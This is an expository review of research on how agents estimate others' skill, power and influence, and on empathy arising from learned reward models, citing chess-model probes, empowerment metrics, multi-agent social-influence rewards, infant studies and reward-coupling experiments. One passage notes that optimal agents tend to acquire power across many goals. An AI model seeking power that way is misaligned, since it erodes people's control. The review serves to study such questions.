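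Karvonen then fitted linear probes to a network's activity between turns 25 and 35 to classify White's rating as below 1550 or above 2050. For the larger network, which had 50 million parameters, the best probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the same network with random weights. A probe can therefore get some information about skill from the moves without the network having learned anything. The test also left out players rated in between, who made up most of the data and are harder to tell apart. A probe that estimated White's exact rating had an average error of 150 points, compared with 215 for an untrained network.

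To test whether the network used this information, Karvonen built a skill vector. One version was the network's average activity in 2,000 games between strong players minus its average activity in 2,000 games between weak players. The table shows how often the larger network beat the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting when Karvonen added or subtracted a skill vector.

| Starting position | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
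|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The large drops are weak evidence on their own because many disturbances would make a network play worse, though over 98% of the network's moves were still legal. The gain after random moves is more informative. Karvonen suggests that a network trained to predict moves treats a game with 20 random moves as one between weak players, and so predicts weak moves. Adding the vector would then correct the network's estimate of the players' skill and let it use an ability it already had.

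### Control over future states

Empowerment measures control without mentioning goals or opponents. It is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions A to the later state S′:

Empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits about the later state that an observer gains from learning the action. The maximum is over every way the agent could choose its actions. If an agent's four possible steps lead to four different places, its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and this drops to zero if a fence blocks all four steps.

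Another measure averages the best return the agent could achieve over many possible reward functions:

Power(s) = E[V*_R(s)]

where V*_R(s) is the highest expected return from state s under reward function R, and E averages over a distribution of reward functions. Suppose an agent can visit one of k patches, and the value of each is a random number between 0 and 1. The expected value of the best patch is k/(k + 1), so the agent's power is 0.50 with one patch, 0.67 with two and 0.75 with three. The answer depends on the distribution, which the researcher has to choose. AI safety researchers are interested in such measures partly because optimal agents tend to acquire power across a wide range of goals, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) note in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*.

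### Estimating how much power a person has

Both formulas describe what an ideal chooser could do. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, wanted a measure for people, who make mistakes. They define a person's power in state s as

W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)^ζ

where the sum runs over possible goals g, and V(s, g) is the probability that the person would reach g if they pursued it. They set ζ to 2, which favours reliable outcomes. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. One who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

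The measure requires a model of what the person would do for every goal they might have, but not a guess about what they currently want. In the 2025 version, a goal is a set of states the person might want to reach, and every possible course of events must fulfil at least one goal on the list. The simulated person acts out of habit some of the time and otherwise follows a softmax rule with precision β. They also have fixed beliefs about how other people behave, and expect the robot to take the worst action its commitments allow. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this last assumption to give the robot a reason to make commitments, not because it is realistic.

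These assumptions can greatly change the estimate of power. Suppose a robot offers a person k buttons that each fulfil a different goal, and the person picks the right one with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1). With β = 2, their power is 0.63 bits with two buttons and 1.09 with six, but it falls to 0.65 with twenty because they make more mistakes when they have more options. With β = 4, twenty buttons give them 3.46 bits. An observer that must estimate β from behaviour faces the earlier problem of separating goals from rationality.

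As a test, the researchers trained a robot with the objective of increasing the power of one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched a key, opened the door and moved out of the way, without being told where the person wanted to go. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) later derived nearly the same formula from explicit requirements. For example, adding an unreachable goal must not change a person's power, and a person's total power in two independent games must equal the sum of their power in each. Someone still has to supply the model of human behaviour.

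Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ask how such measures relate to what an observer can learn. They define goal revelation as the mutual information between a person's goal and the resulting sequence of states. An example shows how this differs from power. Someone is equally likely to want any of four drinks. They press the button labelled with the drink they want if there is one, and otherwise press a button at random.

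| Machine | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Drinks they can get when they want them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four buttons, correct labels | 2 bits | 2 bits | All four |
| Four buttons, every label wrong | 2 bits | 2 bits | None |
| Sixteen buttons that only change the colour of a lamp | 4 bits | 0 bits | None |

An observer who knows how the second machine's labels are wrong can infer the person's goal perfectly from the drink that comes out, although the person never gets what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that enough power, in the sense of attaining goals, guarantees some goal revelation, and that revelation can never exceed empowerment. Neither guarantee holds in reverse. In simulations of random one-step environments, the three measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time, even though the researchers had excluded cases like the last two machines.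 They also suggest monitoring users' power in deployed systems by comparing how often people achieve the goals they pursue with how often they would achieve them by chance.

### Influence over what others do

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure the influence of an agent's action a on another agent's action b by asking how the other would have acted if the first had done something else. Their formula compares the other agent's policy after a with its average policy over the actions the first agent might have taken:

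c(a) = Σ p(b | a) log₂ [p(b | a) / p(b)], where p(b) = Σ p(b | a′) p(a′)

The first sum runs over b and the second over the alternatives a′. All the probabilities are for the same situation. If there are several other agents, their terms are added together.

Suppose B cooperates with probability 0.9 if A arrives early and 0.1 if A arrives late, and A does each half the time, so B cooperates half the time overall. The influence of arriving early is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits, and arriving late has the same influence. The average over A's actions, here also 0.53 bits, is the mutual information between A's and B's actions.

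This figure depends on how often A takes each action as well as on how B responds. If A arrives early nine days in ten, B cooperates 82% of the time overall, and the average influence falls to 0.21 bits although B's responses are unchanged. Arriving early now has an influence of 0.04 bits and arriving late 1.79, because only the rare action moves B's behaviour far from its average. The maximum average influence, over all possible frequencies of arriving early, is again 0.53 bits, which is A's empowerment over B's action.

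### Rewarding agents for influence

Jaques and colleagues added this quantity, c, by hand to each agent's reward, which became αe + βc, where e is the ordinary game reward and α and β are weights. In the first experiment, they computed influence from the other agents' actual policies. In another, each agent learned a model of the others by predicting their next actions with a cross-entropy loss. To estimate its influence, the agent then gave this model actions it had not taken and compared the forecasts.

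Groups of five agents played two social dilemmas with apples as rewards. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents stop picking them to clean a river. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick them too fast. The table shows the group's total reward at the end of training.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion, from earlier work | 275 | 750 |
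| Influence, from others' actual policies | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence, through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, from a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence reward beat ordinary reinforcement learning, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. The researchers ran each method five times with the best settings they found for it. In Harvest they excluded runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because that leaves more apples for the other agents and raises the total.

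In a control experiment, agents learned to predict others' actions but received no reward for influence. They earned more than ordinary agents but less than agents that were also rewarded for influence. Learning to predict others therefore helped somewhat in these games, perhaps by improving what the network encoded.

One agent in Cleanup influenced others by moving only when it was going after an apple, so a neighbour that could not see the apple could tell from the movement that one was there. In a separate test, an agent could free another from a box or eat from an endless supply of apples outside. Agents without the influence reward never opened the box, while agents with it did so in 88% of episodes. Their reward contained no term for the trapped agent's welfare, but opening the box earned them the influence reward because it changed what the other agent did.

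The same formula could reward bullying, because agents in Cleanup and Harvest can fine one another 50 points, and a threat that reliably changes a neighbour's behaviour counts as influence. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that agents may influence each other in non-cooperative ways, but argue that messages are safer because a listener can ignore one that doesn't help it. In their experiments, agents that were influenced more by messages also tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But these agents met repeatedly, so a liar would have lost its influence, and the researchers caution that the benefit to listeners may not hold in a single encounter. The later paper *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concentrates a group's influence on key parts of the environment to make coordination last longer.

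### Mistaking a common cause for influence

Now suppose B ignores A, but both hear a bell that the observer cannot hear. The bell rings on half of all mornings. When it rings, A arrives early, and B cooperates with probability 0.9. When it doesn't, A arrives late, and B cooperates with probability 0.1.

The observer sees the same thing it saw in the earlier example and computes an influence of 0.53 bits, although the true influence is zero. Watching for more mornings won't correct the mistake, because the two cases produce the same data. Training the observer to predict won't correct it either, because A's arrival is the observer's best clue to what B will do.

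The error appears when something other than the bell sets A's arrival time. Writing do(a) for an action set from outside, and c for whether the bell rings, the two probabilities are

p(b | a) = Σ p(b | a, c) p(c | a)

p(b | do(a)) = Σ p(b | a, c) p(c)

The first uses what can be inferred about the bell from A's action, while the second uses how often the bell rings regardless of that action. Here the first probability of cooperation is 0.9 or 0.1, depending on A's action, and the second is 0.5 for either action.

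An agent is better placed to measure its own influence than an outsider is. Jaques and colleagues argue that their experiments contain no hidden common cause because they built the agents and know every input to each one. If A heard the bell, it could take the bell into account, and the remaining variation in its arrivals would come from its own random choices. But if A always arrives on time when the bell rings, no variation remains, and its model has no data on what B does when the bell rings and A is late. Any prediction for that case would be a guess.

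### What the observer can learn by intervening

An observer that can act could measure its own influence on B by choosing its actions at random and recording how B responds. To learn about A's influence, it has to change A's behaviour without affecting B in any other way. For example, it could leave a few berries where only A can see them, on randomly chosen mornings. Suppose this makes A arrive early 90% of the time. On those mornings, B's cooperation should rise from 50% to 82% if A influences B, but stay at 50% if the bell explains everything.

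The test fails if B also notices the berries, or if A realises that someone is testing it and behaves differently. The test also works only for actions the observer can bring about. An observer might lure a neighbour to the patch early, but it may have no safe way to make that neighbour start a fight.

### Why unused power leaves little trace

An observer can infer strength from results only when agents compete. If every neighbour gives way to A, the observer never sees A win a fight. Similarly, if A always arrives early, the formula above gives an influence of zero, even if B would behave quite differently on a morning when A was late.

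Control can be even harder to detect. Suppose one of two neighbours has a key to a food store but never uses it, and nobody else knows about the key. The two neighbours behave identically, so learning to predict them gives the observer no reason to tell them apart.

Other agents' behaviour sometimes reveals power that agent A has but isn't using. Neighbours who know A is strong may step aside when it arrives, but they may also do so because they like A or out of habit. Bargaining position is similarly hard to infer because it depends on what each side could do if they failed to agree.

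Heitzig and Potham's measures can count unused power because they use a model of what would happen if the person pursued each goal, whether or not they have ever pursued it. The observer therefore needs a world model that is accurate about actions nobody has taken, and past behaviour may offer few chances to check it.

### How people learn who outranks whom

Infants form expectations about contests before they can speak. In *Big and Mighty*, Thomsen, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2011) showed them a large and a small figure crossing a platform in opposite directions and bumping into each other until one gave way. Ten-month-olds expected the large one to win. According to a European Commission summary, eight-month-olds had no such expectation and nine-month-olds had only some understanding. This age pattern is compatible with learning from experience but does not prove it, since an ability can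 also mature late.

Infants also take allies into account. In *Infants infer third-party social dominance relationships*, two figures of the same size from rival groups came into conflict. Infants aged 9 to 12 months expected a figure to win only if its group could see the conflict. When one group had three members and the other two, but a barrier blocked the allies' view, the infants had no expectation about which figure would win, so they were not simply counting allies.

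*Representation of stable social dominance relations by human infants* (Mascaro and Csibra, 2012) found that infants expect the winner of one conflict to win the next against the same opponent. The infants seemed to treat dominance as a relation between two agents, whereas an Elo rating belongs to one agent and predicts results against everybody. Infants may still expect these relations to form a linear order. In *Human infants' learning of social structures* (Mascaro and Csibra, 2014), 15-month-olds found circular dominance patterns, which Elo ratings cannot represent, harder to learn than linear ones.

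Physical force helps infants learn these relations. In *Infants' representation of social hierarchies in absence of physical dominance*, Bas and Sebastian-Galles (2021) showed infants two women of similar build who both reached for a teddy bear. The women exchanged looks, then one took the bear and the other stepped back. The two then competed for an armchair. Eighteen-month-olds watched the screen for 98% of the final part if the earlier loser got the chair and 84% if the earlier winner did. Fifteen-month-olds showed no difference. Each group had only 16 infants, and the difference between the ages was barely significant (p = 0.047).

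In *Computations Underlying Social Hierarchy Learning*, Kumaran, Banino and colleagues (2016) had 28 adults learn the order of power among nine people in each of two fictitious companies. Participants practised only on pairs who were adjacent in the order, with feedback about who had more power, and then had to compare people further apart. Counting wins wouldn't reveal the order, because everyone except the top and bottom person won and lost equally often in the practice pairs.

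The researchers compared an Elo-style model with a Bayesian one that tracked its uncertainty. The Bayesian model fitted at least 22 of the 28 participants better in each company, mostly because of its advantage early in learning. The Elo-style model updates only the ratings of the two people compared, while the Bayesian model also updates its estimates of the others, since learning that the fourth person outranks the fifth can be evidence about the sixth. But participants received direct feedback about who had more power, which a passive observer would lack.

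During the later comparisons, activity in the amygdala and hippocampus tracked the Bayesian model's estimate of the difference in power. These regions also carried information about rank in a task that did not require participants to use rank. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex reflected updates to beliefs about the participant's own company, but not about a friend's company.

In *A specific brain network for a social map in the human brain* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), 29 people played a story game in which they interacted with fictional characters. The researchers placed each character on a map with two axes, affiliation (closeness) and power, and updated its position as the story went on. Activity in the hippocampus varied with the character's direction from the player on this map, and activity in the precuneus varied with its distance. A more detailed analysis also linked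 distance to the hippocampus.

This replicated an earlier study, but the researchers had chosen the two axes in advance. The direction they measured also combines power with affiliation, so a response to it is not a response to power alone. According to *Social knowledge about others is anchored to self-knowledge in the hippocampal formation*, no study has yet shown that such findings are specific to map-like representations of social knowledge.

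## Applying one's own reward model to others, and whether concern follows

An observer that has worked out what another agent wants and can do still has no reason to help it. Beren Millidge's essay *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* proposes that an agent can gain such a reason as a side effect of learning about its own rewards. Other researchers have since built agents that use their own experience to judge other agents' situations.

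### How a reward model could spill over to others

A brain receives only a few kinds of reward signal, such as pain or the taste of food, but its world model can represent a vast number of situations. An animal can't try them all, so it has to learn a reward model that also covers situations it has only imagined. As in the earlier example of hunger, this model can also respond to another animal's state if the embeddings for self and other lie close together. Millidge expects them to overlap because a world model that kept them entirely separate would need separate copies of every concept for the self and for others, which would take at least twice the storage and data.

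If the theory is right, empathy should vary continuously with how similar the other individual is to oneself. Millidge cites large studies in which people empathised more with their own group and with species closely related to humans. Empathy should also appear in all mammals and birds, since they combine a general world model with learned rewards. Rats that watch another rat receive shocks become more sensitive to pain themselves, and rats will refuse to pull a lever for food if doing so also shocks another rat. Artificial networks that learn among other agents should also develop units that respond to an action whoever performs it, like the "mirror neurons" neuroscientists have described in animals.

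The evidence from animals fits the theory, but natural selection could also have produced much the same pattern by favouring concern for relatives and group members directly.

According to Millidge, a capable world model will learn to understand others whether or not the agent cares about them, and caring requires that the reward model also respond to their states. AIXI, a theoretical agent that understands people only to exploit them, lacks this response because it doesn't have to learn its rewards.

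### A worked example with two features

A very small reward model shows when the spillover occurs and how long it lasts. Suppose an agent predicts its own reward as

predicted reward = w₁ × eating + w₂ × self

where "eating" is 1 if someone is eating and "self" is 1 if the situation is about the agent. The agent really receives 1 when it eats and 0 otherwise. Both weights start at zero, and training reduces the squared error.

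If the agent learns only from its own experience, "self" is always 1. The moments without food push w₂ to 0, and the meals push w₁ to 1. The model therefore predicts a reward of 1 when the neighbour eats, just as it does when the agent eats.

Now the agent also watches its neighbour eating and not eating, as often as it does each itself, and receives no reward either way. The best fit is w₁ = w₂ = 1/3, so the predicted reward for the neighbour's meal drops to 1/3. The model can't fit the data better because it adds the effects of the two features separately, while reward comes only when both are present. With a third feature, which is 1 only when the agent itself eats, training can move all the weight there, and the prediction for the neighbour's meal then falls to 0.

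| Training data | Features | Predicted reward when the neighbour eats |
|---|---|---|
| Own experience only | eating, self | 1 |
| One meal of the neighbour's for every ten of its own | eating, self | 0.83 |
| As many meals of the neighbour's as of its own | eating, self | 0.33 |
| Own experience only | eating, self, self and eating | 0.50 |
| As many meals of the neighbour's as of its own | eating, self, self and eating | 0 |

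The 0.50 arises because "eating" and "self and eating" always occur together when the agent itself eats, so training splits the weight equally between them. Spillover is therefore largest in an agent that has seen little of others or has only coarse features. A better world model gives the agent finer features, which it can use once it has enough experience.

### The objection from further learning

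Steven Byrnes, who studies human social instincts with AI safety in mind, first raised this problem in the comments on Millidge's essay. Suppose a person's reward model predicts a treat whenever someone else eats chocolate. The treat never comes, so each prediction produces an error signal, and the brain should learn to stop making it.

Byrnes developed the objection in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024). Tofu and feta look alike, but liking tofu doesn't make an adult like feta. Eating tofu and watching a friend eat it are also alike in some ways, but a person chews and gets full only in the first case. A world model has to distinguish the two to predict these differences, and once it does, the reward model can learn a different value for each.

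Byrnes grants that the spillover can happen briefly. A baby who likes hugs might enjoy seeing someone else get one, until it learns that it doesn't feel other people's hugs. The overlap in concepts lasts longer, since thinking about Ahmed's tofu still involves the concept of tofu, but Byrnes expects this overlap alone to produce no motivation.

Adults still wince when they see someone take a punch, which looks like a counterexample. Byrnes replies that a needless flinch has almost no downside. Even if a flash in the corner of the eye precedes a blow only 2% of the time, tensing up every time is worthwhile, so it makes sense for the brain to correct such false alarms slowly. Changing one's plans for another person's sake has a bigger downside. Byrnes also thinks the brain devotes far more neurons to judging whether a thought is good or bad than to deciding when to cringe, so it should be able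 to learn finer distinctions when judging thoughts.

Another reader suggested that the error signal might often be missing, because in a close-knit group the well-being of others predicts one's own. In the three-feature example, if the neighbour's meals bring the agent a full meal half the time, the model will correctly learn to predict 0.5. But the agent is then expecting a benefit to itself, and that expectation will disappear if the neighbour stops sharing. Byrnes similarly points out that people give up many childhood habits once their circumstances change. A child's dependence on its parents therefore does not explain why adults are kind to strangers.

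In the comments, Millidge accepted much of the objection, agreeing that people often lose empathy with age and repeated exposure. Millidge suggested that when they don't, another part of the brain might take the error signal, check whether it concerns a friend or an enemy, and issue a real reward or punishment. Millidge also agreed that strong optimisation would eliminate the effect, but hoped that designers could use it as a starting point and strengthen it through training.

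This reply changes the theory considerably, because if a separate mechanism has to turn the spillover into real reward, the overlap between self and other contributes to concern but can't produce it alone. Byrnes finds the idea reasonable but vague, and wants to know what the mechanism is.

### A predictor that never gets corrected

*Social drives 1* (2025), a later essay by Byrnes, explains his proposal with the example of a spider. An innate circuit can detect a spider in view and produce a negative reward. If the reward model were the only part that generalised, a person could close their eyes, receive no more negative reward, and learn that an unseen spider is harmless. The fear lasts because the generalisation happens earlier, in the system that produces the reward. Believing that a spider is nearby is enough to trigger actual negative reward, so the reward model has no error to correct.

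*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) applies this to other people's feelings, in four steps:

1. A predictor learns which patterns of brain activity go with pleasure or displeasure. It learns only while the person is attending to their own body.
2. When the person notices someone else, an innate signal briefly turns attention away from their own bodily sensations. Activity related to feelings then reflects how the other person seems to feel.
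3. The predictor responds to this activity, but its learning is switched off, so it doesn't discover that the feeling belongs to someone else.
4. An innate circuit turns the predictor's output into reward. If the other person counts as a friend, their pleasure is rewarding. If they count as an enemy, the sign flips and their suffering is rewarding.

In terms of the worked example, the agent keeps the model it fitted to its own experience, which predicts 1 for the neighbour's meal, and never refits it to what it sees of the neighbour. It then adds the prediction to its own reward or subtracts it, following a rule that evolved rather than one it learned. Byrnes is fairly confident about the predictors but describes the particular circuit for compassion and spite as speculative and oversimplified at best.

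The mechanism would also have side effects. Since a friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, a person can get relief by helping or by looking away. *Social drives 1* lists other ways to avoid the discomfort, such as coming to see the sufferer as an enemy, unimportant, less than a person, or actually fine.

### Understanding without concern in people

Millidge summarises research that divides human empathy into three processes with separable brain circuits. Working out what others think involves areas such as the temporo-parietal junction. Feeling something of another's pain involves areas including the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. The motivation to help involves regions that also serve other goals. All three tend to occur together in realistic situations, so separable circuits don't show that people commonly have one without the others.

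Changes in concern for different groups are more informative. Millidge describes a study that recorded the brain activity of Israeli Jewish and Palestinian Arab adolescents. Both groups showed an early empathic response to people on either side of the conflict. Top-down processing then suppressed the response to the other side, while the response to their own side grew. This suggests that context can change how much another person's state matters after the brain has registered it. The finding fits both Byrnes's friend-or-enemy switch and Millidge's view that learning reshapes an automatic response.

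Helping in rats depends on relationships too. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes cites experiments in which rats freed other trapped rats only if the two were on friendly terms. Byrnes notes that the helper needn't simulate the other rat's feelings, since it might simply find the other's happy squeaks rewarding.

Spite is perhaps the clearest everyday case of understanding another person's feelings without concern for them. In the discussion under Millidge's essay, Byrnes imagines being pleased that Alice, who stole a kettle, burns her fingers on it. The pleasure depends on believing that it hurts her, and it remains even if nobody ever sees her reaction.

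Psychopathy also seems an obvious example, but Millidge doubts the popular view that people with psychopathy are normal apart from lacking empathy. They often also have blunted emotions, take excessive risks and learn poorly from punishment, which Millidge takes as a sign that their learned reward models are generally abnormal. These traits would also fit damage to an innate social circuit that shares brain regions with other kinds of learning, so they don't distinguish between the two theories.

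### Coupling one agent's needs to another's

Artificial agents allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can give an agent knowledge of another's need with or without a stake in it. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) does this with a food-sharing task based on experiments with capuchin monkeys. One agent, the Possessor, has food and chooses at each step whether to eat or to pass food to the Partner, which cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy drops to low with probability 0.1 per step unless the agent gets food, and low energy stays low until the agent gets food. An episode ends early if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

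The Possessor tries to keep its body near a healthy state, as in homeostasis. Its drive D measures how far it is from that state, and its reward is the fall in D from one step to the next, times a constant. The drive is −ln 0.95 = 0.05 when energy is high and −ln 0.05 = 3.00 when it is low. In some conditions, the researchers coupled the two agents' drives:

D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

Suppose the Possessor's energy is high, the Partner's is low, and the constant is 1. Passing food gives the Possessor a 10% chance of losing 2.94, an expected loss of 0.29, and without coupling it gains nothing in return. Coupling adds a gain of half of 2.94, or 1.47, so the net expected benefit on that step is 1.18.

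| Condition | Sees the Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passed food often, whether or not the Partner needed it |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passed food more selectively, when the Partner was low |

The Possessor therefore shared food when it had a stake in the Partner's need, but not when it only saw that need. Knowing the need still helped a coupled agent target its help better. The same pattern appeared when the Possessor had to fetch food and carry it across a small grid. It also appeared in an open field where both agents could move and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. Agents without coupling did not learn to rescue each other there, even though each might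 need rescuing.

Yoshida and Man show that, under the basic task's rewards, eating is always the best choice for an uncoupled Possessor, so a competent learner has no reason to share food, no matter what it observes. Spillover is also unlikely in this experiment because the network receives the Partner's energy as a separate input and the reward comes from an exact formula. The experiment therefore shows that knowing about another's need doesn't by itself motivate this kind of agent to help, but it doesn't test Millidge's theory. Whether an agent could come to help without any reward term for others is a separate question.

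### Reading another's state from one's own expressions

In those experiments, the simulator told the agents about each other's energy. Yoshida and Man then made the Possessor infer it from the Partner's "emotional expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed random network produced from the Partner's internal state. The Possessor had an identical network. It could observe both its own energy and its own expression, so it trained a decoder to recover the first from the second:

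J = (1/N) Σ (decoder(own expression) − own energy)²

It then applied the decoder to the Partner's expression. This works because the designers built in the assumption that both agents express the same state in the same way.

In the grid task, coupled agents with a trained decoder kept both agents alive for an average of 2,147 steps. The average was 2,625 steps when they also received the Partner's expression as an input, and 2,812 when they received the decoded state instead. With these inputs but no coupling, the average was about 350.

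Coupled agents also did fairly well with an untrained decoder, averaging between 1,125 and 1,628 steps depending on the condition, so some of the helping in this task did not depend on an accurate reading of the Partner. Yoshida and Man didn't expect this result and leave its cause open. A random decoder's output still changes with the Partner's energy, so an agent trying to reduce the supposed drive may sometimes keep the Partner fed by chance. The averages have uncertainties of up to 800 steps, which would fit a mixture of lucky and unlucky runs.

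### Estimating another's reward by putting oneself in its place

Game-playing agents with social preferences have usually received the other agents' rewards directly, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. An earlier method, empathic deep Q-learning, had an agent apply its own estimates of value to the situation another agent was in. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, use a similar idea to supply the missing rewards. During training, each of their agents receives the observations and actions of the others but only its own reward. Agent i trains a reward model f on its own experience by minimising

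L = ½ E[(f(oᵢ, aᵢ, oᵢ′) − rᵢ)²]

where o is the observation before the action a, o′ is the one after it, and r is the reward. It then estimates agent j's reward as

r̂ᵢⱼ = f(oⱼ, aⱼ, oⱼ′)

The method estimates the reward agent i would expect to receive in j's place. It evaluates what happens to j rather than inferring rewards from j's choices, so unlike inverse reinforcement learning, it doesn't assume that j chooses well.

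The design also avoids the correction that Byrnes describes. Each observation is centred on the agent it belongs to. Agent i may well learn that it gets no reward when an apple is eaten elsewhere in its own view, but it evaluates j from j's view, where j is at the centre and looks just as i does in its own. Training never compares i's estimate for j with the reward i received at that moment.

An agent can still lose the ability to recognise rewards in anyone's experience, including other agents'. This happens if it spends all its time on work that brings it no reward, because its recent experience then contains no examples to learn from. Mohamed and colleagues therefore keep training each agent on a store of its own past steps that had a nonzero reward.

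These estimates do not make an agent care about others, because the agent learns only the estimates and the designers write the social term that uses them. The designers also chose the weight of that term by testing which settings gave the group a high total reward or a fair division of it, neither of which was any agent's own objective.

### Inequity aversion

One of the social terms is simple benevolence, which adds a multiple of the others' average outcome to the agent's reward. Another is inequity aversion, which comes from work in behavioural economics by Fehr and Schmidt. Hughes and colleagues gave it to reinforcement learning agents in an earlier study, using the others' true rewards. For agent i among N agents, the term is

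Fᵢ = −α/(N − 1) Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where the sums run over the other agents and x is a discounted running total of each agent's reward. The weight α penalises being behind and β penalises being ahead.

Depending on the two weights, aversion to inequality can motivate an agent to share when it is ahead or to sabotage others when it is behind. Suppose there are only two agents and a single decision. An agent with 10 berries that gives one to a neighbour with none loses 1 but narrows the gap by 2, which is worthwhile if β is above 1/2. If the agent is the one with none, it might accept a loss of 1 to destroy 5 of the neighbour's berries. This would shrink the gap from 10 to 6, which is worthwhile if α is above 1/4.

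A running total can also be misleading for agents that do useful work. An agent that has just cleaned a river has a low total, even though apples will soon grow for it. Mohamed and colleagues therefore tested a look-ahead, which adds the future return that agent i would expect in j's position.

They either add the social term to the reward, so that the agent tries to earn it, or keep the reward selfish and use the term to change how training adjusts the policy. Training normally makes an action more likely if things then went better than expected for the agent. In the second version, the adjustment also depends on whether things went better than expected for the others, judged by the agent's own standards.

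### Total return, the poorest agent and Nash welfare

A high total can hide an agent with nothing, so the researchers also report the lowest return of any agent and the group's Nash welfare. Nash welfare is essentially the geometric mean of the returns. Their version is

NW = exp[(1/N) Σ log(1 + max(Rᵢ + c, 0))] − 1

where Rᵢ is agent i's average return per episode and c is a constant that allows for negative returns. With c = 0, two agents with 50 each have a Nash welfare of 50. The figure is about 31 if one has 90 and the other 10, and about 9 if one has 100 and the other nothing.

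With a plain geometric mean, doubling all of Ada's rewards does not change which division scores best, because it multiplies the score of every possible division by the same factor. This removes part of the difficulty of comparing Ada's rewards with Ben's, although the result still depends on what counts as zero for each of them.

### Results in three games

In Escape Room, each of five agents can wait, pull a lever and lose 1, or stand at the door. If at least three pull at once, each agent at the door receives 10, so the best total is 17. Selfish agents never learned to pull reliably. Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards and the look-ahead reached 17, as did agents with the true rewards. The other two games are versions of Cleanup (five agents) and Harvest (seven agents). The table shows averages over eight training runs.

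| Agents | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: poorest | Cleanup: Nash welfare | Harvest: total | Harvest: poorest | Harvest: Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No social term | 248 | 5 | 37 | 211 | 28 | 30 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 70 | 657 | 1 | 6 |
| Benevolent, estimates in the policy update | 1,286 | 83 | 214 | 416 | 9 | 36 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 96 | 178 | −1,935 | −771 | 0 |
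| Inequity-averse, estimates in the reward, with look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 270 | 271 | 0 | 15 |

Agents did not need to see each other's rewards to cooperate in Cleanup. The benevolent agents that saw each other's true rewards produced the most, but they split into eaters and cleaners. Their two poorest members did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Among the inequity-averse agents that estimated each other's rewards, the two poorest did 51% of the cleaning, compared with 40% under an equal split. Each of these agents ate about a fifth of the apples.

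The fairer division came from using the estimated rewards in the policy update, so it does not show that estimated rewards are fairer than true ones. When Mohamed and colleagues replaced the true rewards in the benevolent agents' reward with estimates, the poorest agent again earned nothing and Nash welfare was only 85. The inequity-averse agents with estimates also had the look-ahead, which roughly doubled their total, while those with true rewards in the table did not. Mohamed and colleagues think true rewards made the cleaners look too far behind, so agents with a strong dislike of being ahead stopped eating.

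Harvest was harder. Each agent can fire a beam that subtracts 1 from its own reward and 50 from the target's, and this large penalty dominated what the reward models learned. Inequity-averse agents with true rewards had a reason to fire at anyone ahead of them, and their total reward became strongly negative. Benevolent agents with estimated rewards learned to leave apples for later and earned twice the selfish agents' total. But a control that only rescaled each agent's own reward, with no information about the others, had the highest Nash welfare, at 42, so a good fairness score in this game is not evidence of a social preference.

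In Escape Room, the high total depended on the same three agents losing reward by pulling the lever in every episode while the other two left. The researchers added a running record of who had been ahead in past episodes and reduced the value of further gains for those agents. The inequity-averse agents then shared the lever, and even the worst-off gained 1.27 per episode on average, but the total fell to about 13. Each agent pulled about 35% of the time, but they had no way to agree on whose turn it was, so exactly three pulled together in 18% of first attempts, as independent choices would produce.

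### When agents see less or want different things

In the main experiments, every agent saw the whole map. When Mohamed and colleagues limited each agent's view to 15 × 15 squares, benevolent agents with estimates in the policy update kept cooperating and produced about 1,280 apples in Cleanup. Inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead earned only about 400 with a memory and nothing without one.

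The problem was the look-ahead, not the reward estimates, whose correlation with the true rewards stayed at 0.98 or higher. Without the look-ahead, the inequity-averse agents harvested 111 apples, and adding it to agents with the true rewards also reduced their harvest to nothing. An agent can tell from a neighbour's small window that the neighbour has just eaten an apple, but estimating the neighbour's future from that window is much harder. The errors created apparent gaps between the agents, and the agents that disliked being ahead reacted to those gaps.

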